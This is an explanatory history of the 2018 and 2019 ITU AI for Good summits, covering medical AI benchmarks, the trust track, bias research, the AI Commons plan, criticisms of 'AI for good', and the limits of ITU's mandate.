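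An example from the summit shows why keeping test data secret is not enough. Wojciech Samek, who worked at Wiegand's institute, had examined a program that did well in an international image-recognition contest. It recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, because many of the horse pictures came from websites that added one. Researchers had reported the error rates for years without noticing. A medical program could learn to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of a disease, and it would pass a secret test if the test images came from the same hospital. A good benchmark therefore needs cases from places that supplied none of the training data, and these are expensive to collect and hard to share.

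The group grew to more than 20 topic groups, including one on snakebite. Members ran trial audits of AI tools, but the most influential results were probably documents. WHO published guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021, which the focus group counted among its deliverables, and considerations for regulators in 2023, which one of the group's working parties had drafted. The focus group closed that year, and ITU, WHO and WIPO started a Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the work. The focus group had lasted far longer than most conference proposals, but it had not created a routine certification, so a hospital choosing between two products still could not look up how each had scored.

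### Trust becomes a track

The organisers put most of the discussion of risk in a separate track called "trust in AI". CSER's *UN Conference* (2018) records that a joint team from two Cambridge research centres led it. Cave explained the track's three themes with imagined cases. In the first, farmers refuse an irrigation app that would save water, because they do not know its developers or who profits from their data. In the second, two neighbouring countries race to lead in AI, stop cooperating and close their ethics programmes. In the third, a skin-cancer program is right 95 per cent of the time and doctors 80 per cent, but the doctors abandon the program after it makes a mistake no doctor would make.

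Each theme had three projects. The team wanted to develop apps with East African farmers and mental health patients, and to study how automation might affect social stability in developing countries. Other projects compared what trust and fairness mean in different cultures, or examined what policymakers need to know to judge whether a system is reliable. To find more projects, the leaders launched Trustfactory.ai, an incubator that would award small grants. Rossi asked people from elsewhere to join because, she said, the founders "come more or less from the same culture".

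Trust was an awkward heading for these issues. The farmers in Cave's example may be right to refuse the app, and if so, the remedy is to change who controls the data rather than how the farmers feel. Cave recognised this and said that developers must earn trust. But the Cambridge participant found that much of the discussion across the summit was about how to get people to trust systems built "for their own good". *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* also records the opposing argument that AI should comply with human rights, which have a basis in binding law, and that in Amnesty International's experience only hard law holds the powerful to account.

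### What dropped out

None of the four tracks or 35 projects addressed two of the gravest warnings of 2017, about autonomous weapons and about machines given the wrong goal. The organisers had expertise on weapons to draw on, since the UN's disarmament office and disarmament research institute were both partners, according to UNICC's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2018). Anja Kaspersen of the disarmament office also moderated the plenary at which Wallach spoke. He listed the weaponisation of AI among the past year's developments and cited the UN's talks on autonomous weapons as an example of people making no progress because they used words differently. Mukhisa Kituyi, the head of the UN's trade and development body, also mentioned such weapons briefly in ITU's *Welcome Address* (2018). Russell, who had used the story of King Midas to warn about machines given the wrong goal,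 spent both his presentations on satellites.

The new format probably explains much of this. A weapons treaty was not something participants could bring 40 per cent ready, and governments were already discussing the subject elsewhere at the UN. Banifatemi estimated that the projects would take six months to three years, a timetable that does not suit research on controlling very capable machines. Wallach thought such research worthwhile, "just in case we accidentally invent it", but considered it a matter for researchers and worried that talk of the distant future would distract people from present problems.

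The keynote speaker, the mathematician Roger Penrose, gave a different reason for calm. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which applies to any set of rules for proving mathematical statements that a computer could check. If you trust the rules never to prove anything false, you can construct a statement that you know is true but that the rules cannot prove. Penrose concluded that human understanding goes beyond rules, and so beyond computers. He acknowledged one reply, that people may follow rules too complicated for them to know. When someone asked about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might threaten human existence, Penrose said he would worry only about future devices that used the physics he believed underlies consciousness. This does not answer Russell's argument, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively without being conscious.

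### Doing good and avoiding harm

Wallach made a serious attempt to put risk back at the centre. He called the 2017 summit "a bit naive" about what would happen once someone had gathered all the data on Africa or Asia. He distinguished "outwardly turning" AI for good, which applies AI to problems such as hunger, from "inwardly turning" AI for good, which aims to limit the harm AI itself does. The two can conflict. He argued that automation may increase inequality and take away jobs, and that the people it hurts most will be the poor whom other AI projects are trying to help.

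Kirkpatrick also saw a conflict over data. He spoke of "missed use" alongside misuse. Privacy is a human right, he said, but so are food, water and health care, and people suffer when nobody uses data that could have improved public services. Wiegand replied that the Nazis had used a German census of the 1930s to kill people, and that many countries now gave up privacy without proof of a benefit. Kirkpatrick wanted citizens to decide case by case how much risk to accept. He also proposed a compulsory pause before anyone builds a risky system, to consider the harm that misusing it or not using it could cause.

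The project sessions had no shared way to make such judgements. The Cambridge participant found the discussion confused on this point and gave the example of scanning crowds with high-resolution cameras to find potential criminals, which might reduce crime but would also put everyone in a public place under surveillance. One of the smart-city leaders presented something similar as an advantage, saying that poor people with mobile phones were "totally digitally included", so "we can track them".

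The cattle project had the same difficulty. Celine Herweijer of PwC had pointed out that poachers could use a tool for protecting rhinos to kill them. A map of every herd would be just as useful to raiders, but Russell did not mention this when he presented the project. Beyond bias, the participant heard little about power or human rights, except from Joe Westby of Amnesty and from campaigners "muttering in the breaks". This account was somewhat harsh on Kirkpatrick and Wallach, who had both raised human rights on the first day, though neither led a track.

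## The third summit, May 2019: growth, the AI Commons plan and the limits of ITU's role

In 2018 Reinhard Scholl had asked people to lead a project and report back a year later on what had worked. The published accounts of the third summit, on 28–31 May 2019, mention only one such report, from the AI for Health focus group, which by then had 11 topic groups. In its press release for the opening, *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019), ITU called the previous year's 35 proposals "projects" but gave no figure for how many had started. A Japanese attendee wrote in *AI for Good Global Summit 2019* (2020) that more than 150 projects had been launched, but 150 was the number of entries in ITU's online repository.

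### A much larger meeting

The audience had certainly grown. *AI for Good Global Summit 2019参加報告* (Kaneko, 2019), a report for a Japanese standards body, put attendance at more than 2,300, and the telecommunications association PTC (2019) put it at 2,500. Sources disagree about attendance for every year, so the table gives ranges.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Geneva | 470–500 | 500–800 | 2,000–2,500 |
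| Countries | 93 | 49–60 | 90–120 |
| Speakers | 70 | 150 | 300–370 |
| UN partners | 20 | 32 | 37 |

ITU announced on the opening day that participants came from more than 120 countries, but Kaneko put the number at just over 90 that December. ITU may have counted people who registered but did not attend. By Kaneko's figures, about one in six participants was a speaker.

Microsoft was the only platinum sponsor, and its head of sales, Jean-Philippe Courtois, gave an opening keynote. He described a farming project that used drones and sensors, and said the company had put $115 million into three programmes on the environment, disability and humanitarian work. Kaneko thought Microsoft had the strongest presence at the summit, with its own booth and several presentations.

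Five simultaneous "breakthrough sessions" replaced the four tracks of 2018. Kaneko recorded who led them and what they announced.

| Session | Lead | Announced result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | WHO | More work on benchmarks for medical AI |
| Education | Iridescent, a US non-profit | Two programmes with funding |
| Human dignity and equality | UNESCO, UNICEF and others | Policy guidance on AI and children's rights |
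| Scaling AI | Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project, and others | A target of 50 projects with 100 countries in five years |
| Space | XPRIZE | First steps towards common data requirements and principles |

The education session had made the most progress. Its first programme would teach 8,000 children and parents about AI. Backers had committed 825,000 dollars and it needed another 500,000, for a total of about 165 dollars a person. The second, with 325,000 dollars, would train 1,000 people from industry as mentors. Unlike most of the 2018 proposals, both had real budgets. Stuart Russell had hoped in 2017 for AI that could teach, but these programmes were meant to teach people about AI.

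### Gebru, Kurzweil and the dangers on the programme

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-founded the network Black in AI, talked about tests she and a colleague had run on commercial programs that guess from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman. On the darkest skin the programs were right about half the time, no better than chance, she said in Innovation News Network's *Black in AI* (2019). Accuracy rose as skin got lighter. The usual collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so a program could score well overall and still do badly on people with darker skin. The researchers had to assemble a balanced collection before they could measure the problem.

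Synced's *AI for Good, AI for Gender Equality* (2019) quotes a highest error rate of 34.7 per cent from the same research. The figures are compatible, because 34.7 per cent is the rate for darker-skinned women as a group, and the programs did worst on the women with the darkest skin.

Gebru's other examples were about what happens when officials act on the output of such tools. Police software for Oakland, California, predicted crime mainly in Black and brown neighbourhoods, although crime was spread across the city. (She was probably describing a 2016 study of drug offences by Kristian Lum and William Isaac.) The software is trained on police records, which show where officers have made arrests. If police then send more officers to the same streets, they make more arrests there, and the next prediction looks better founded. In another case, police arrested someone after a translation program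 rendered their "good morning" in Arabic as a call to attack.

According to Getting Smart's *AI for Good*, she wanted developers to ask whether to use AI for a task at all, and whether the tools are good enough to do it justly. Better data helps only with the second question. The summit's format made the first easy to skip, because people arrived with an AI project and looked for ways to make it grow.

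Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near*, closed the first day by video link. He showed charts of technology improving exponentially and predicted that people would connect their brains to the cloud and become a hundred times more intelligent. Jürgen Schmidhuber had argued from similar trends in 2017. AI has since advanced quickly enough that such charts now look like a better guide than many listeners probably thought, although nobody has yet extended a brain in this way. Faster progress would not by itself have fixed the problems Gebru described.

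Most of the discussion of risk was closer to Gebru's talk than to the 2017 warnings about weapons and runaway machines. Gender equality was one of the main themes, and Synced cited a World Economic Forum estimate that women made up only 22 per cent of AI professionals. The word "inclusion" came up constantly. The Swiss think tank foraus had worked with AI Commons and others on 11 workshops in eight countries, and its *Inclusion in AI* reported that people rarely defined the word. Some meant unbiased algorithms, and others meant a share of the profits or a say when governments make the rules.

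In their official messages, Houlin Zhao listed autonomous weapons among AI's challenges, and António Guterres wanted international law to prohibit machines that choose and kill targets without human involvement. Guterres called them "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" (Guterres (2019), in *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*). None of the five sessions covered autonomous weapons, although the UN's disarmament office and disarmament research institute were again partners.

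Participants discussed loss of control mostly as a practical matter of supervision. An attendee's notes, published by Virtual Activism, record a recommendation that people should be able to correct an AI system, because a log of its mistakes is useless if nobody acts on it. The notes also quote Kathy Baxter of Salesforce, who compared building AI to raising a child and did not want "delinquent AI systems". Schmidhuber had made nearly the same comparison in 2017, and it has the same weakness here.

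### Why pilots stayed pilots

ITU said that one of the summit's highest priorities was to help promising projects reach a global scale. The organisers planned to do this through the AI Commons, a shared pool of data, tools and expertise. Russell had explained the need for it on the last afternoon of the 2018 summit, in the session transcribed as ITU's *Projects in Action* (2018).

Russell's example was again his work on detecting secret nuclear tests. His team's software worked by late 2010. The first contract had taken two years to negotiate, as he had described in 2017, and a second, identical contract took another two. Some governments did not want better monitoring of the test ban. The software finally went into service in January 2018. Other projects, Russell said, ended in a report and "a nice talk with some smiley faces", and the next year someone else might start again with the same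 idea.

Russell thought shared infrastructure, of the kind he had proposed as "project 0", could break the cycle. He said that AI is only "a little bit of the solution" and that nearly everything else a service needs is the same for forests as for floods, so many projects could split the cost. More projects would also make the data more valuable, which would give someone a reason to launch the next satellite. He also wanted standard contracts and, for each project, a "shepherd" who had already taken one to completion.

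### How the AI Commons would work

Each of the four tracks in 2018 had proposed its own common platform. ITU's *‘Roadmap Zero’ to AI and data commons* lists a shared laboratory for health, Russell's satellite service, the Internet of Cities and Trustfactory.ai. Urs Gasser of Harvard led a team that followed the discussion of data through all the tracks and sketched a six-layer model. The lower three layers were technical. If mobile phones recorded locations in a standard format, for instance, people could label crops on the ground and satellite programs could learn from the labels. Datasets could also carry a note of where they came from and what they were unsuitable for. The upper three covered organisational habits, law and policy, and the knowledge and trust of the people involved.

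The plan that came out of this was partly a matching service. *Democratizing artificial intelligence to power social change* (Jorren, 2019), by a data scientist who attended the 2019 session on scaling, gives Amsterdam's airport as an example. The operations department wants more punctual flights, the digital department has the AI skills, and the airlines and ground handlers have the data. Problems in international development are often split among even more parties, who may never meet.

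In the AI Commons, a "problem owner", such as a mayor or a midwife, would describe a problem. Specialists would look for an existing model in a repository, adapt it with shared data and test it in a "sandbox", an environment with computing power supplied. If the model worked, investors and governments would help it spread. Kaneko calls these stages "Connect", "Build" and "Scale".

Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol proposed to run the pool on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it. It would show who had supplied each dataset and what others had done with it, and it could reward people for sharing. The pool would include both free data and data for sale. McConaghy told the 2018 audience that such a system was already "getting built", partly by him, and Ocean Protocol went on to help lead the 2019 session on scaling. His design dealt well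 with the origin of data but did less to address Russell's delays, which came from lawyers and reluctant governments, though McConaghy did suggest template licences.

Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted to involve social scientists and the people whose data the systems would use. She also wanted the toolkit to include ways to find and correct bias. That would have brought some of the trust track's concerns into every project.

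### From endorsement to three demonstrations

In *Can We Use AI for Global Good?*, Banifatemi (2018) expected the AI Commons to be announced by late in the third quarter of 2018. According to ITU's *Roundtable on Global Initiative On AI and Data Commons*, a founding team that included Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Rossi and the French mathematician Cédric Villani held workshops in Dubai and Montreal in early 2019. But when the third summit closed, ITU was still describing what the AI Commons "will provide".

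ITU wrote that participants had "agreed" on the need for the AI Commons, but the accounts of the summit do not mention a vote. The 23 listed supporters included Bengio's institute Mila, PwC, a Vatican academy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded to work on the problem of machines with the wrong purpose. The list included no governments or large internet companies, and Microsoft, the summit's main sponsor, was also missing. A data commons depends on contributors with data to share, and many of the largest holders had not signed up.

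ITU's standards advisory group discussed the plan in September 2019, and ITU held a roundtable on 30–31 January 2020 to start a "Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons". ITU's *List of Participants* (2020) names 101 people, 23 of whom joined remotely. Only six are listed under African countries, and five of those joined remotely. The programme set aside half an hour for the "formation" of Project Zero, the global service platform that Russell had presented twenty months earlier and that still needed a team.

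The pandemic moved the 2020 summit online. ITU's *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons* lists the launch of a Global Data Pledge in July 2020 and of Project Resilience in October 2021. Project Resilience grew out of an XPRIZE pandemic contest and a demonstration by the IT company Cognizant, according to ITU's *Building a Decision Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues Workshop Report*. It used AI to suggest policies and predict their effects. Cognizant's *Project Resilience* gives climate policy, COVID-19 restrictions and land use as examples.

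These tools may be useful to planners, but they are far from being a pool that a midwife could use. The AI Commons was meant to rescue pilot projects, but it mainly produced a few new ones. This is most likely because Russell's platform needed a permanent budget, and the supporters offered workshops and working groups instead of money.

### Is "AI for good" good?

After the first summit, Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations urged more attention to risks (Evanoff, in *The Inaugural AI for Good Global Summit Is a Milestone*). Mark Latonero, a human rights researcher who had been a panellist at that summit, went further in a November 2019 *Wired* article headlined "AI for good is often bad". He accepted that many projects deserve real excitement, but argued that they can hide the root causes of a problem, that they may experiment on vulnerable people without safeguards, and that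 engineers in places like Silicon Valley know little about the problems they set out to solve (passage reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *AI for good can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards*).

Scholars made related criticisms. Ben Green, then at Harvard, argued in 2019 that computer scientists rarely explain what they mean by "good" or how their tools are supposed to achieve it. Payal Arora, who studies digital culture, has called AI for Good paternalistic towards poorer countries.

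The summit's own speakers had foreseen much of this. Wendell Wallach said in 2018 that he worried less about a shortage of projects than about projects that "mask" other harms from AI (ITU). That year's cattle tracker, for example, might find stolen cows but would do nothing about the reasons people raid them. Russell said in the same session that AI researchers must spend days or weeks with the people who have the problem, and that a colleague at Global Pulse wanted to send graduate students to live with the problem. Gebru doubted that outsiders needed to solve other people's problems at all. According to Virtual Activism, she wanted them to remove barriers, such as visas, that kept those people from taking part.

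The best argument for the organisers is that doing nothing also harms people. A speaker from the company Ada Health told the health session that 400 million people had no access to primary care, and an imperfect diagnostic app might well be better than no help. The organisers also gave critics, including Gebru, a prominent place. They were less open to criticism in 2025. *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025) reported that they asked the AI researcher Abeba Birhane to change her keynote hours before she gave it. The changes concerned references to Israel, Palestine and genocide, and criticism of technology companies.

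Latonero was right about safeguards. The plans for the AI Commons mention ethical guidelines and rules for access to data, but they do not name anyone with the power to reject a harmful project. His headline fits the early summits less well, because few of their projects reached enough people to do much harm or good. If the AI Commons had worked, more projects would have reached that many people, and the lack of anyone to reject harmful ones would have become a serious fault.

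### What ITU could decide

The summit adopted no treaty, declaration or standard. ITU had 193 member governments and some 900 companies, universities and other members (ITU's *AI for Good* (2019)), but the people at the summit had no authority to commit them to anything. Focus groups could contribute ideas to ITU's formal standards work, though ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

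Member states had also been slow to give ITU a role in AI. Some governments proposed a resolution on AI in late 2018 in Dubai, at the four-yearly conference that is ITU's highest body, but others objected and the conference ended without one. ITU therefore ran the 2019 summit, which it called "the leading United Nations platform" for dialogue on AI, without specific instructions on AI from the conference. The conference adopted Resolution 214 in Bucharest in 2022, which supports ITU's work on AI in connection with telecommunications and within its existing mandate but does not make ITU a regulator of AI.

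Governments that wanted common principles were working on them elsewhere. On 22 May 2019, six days before the summit opened, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich states. The principles were not binding either, but governments had negotiated and agreed to them.

The summit's link with intergovernmental talks came later. In 2025 ITU held an AI Governance Dialogue at the summit with 53 UN partners, according to IT-Online (2025). That August the UN General Assembly created a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance and chose to hold its first meeting at the Geneva summit. The Global Dialogue, which takes its mandate from the General Assembly rather than ITU, ran alongside the summit in July 2026, as Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* notes.
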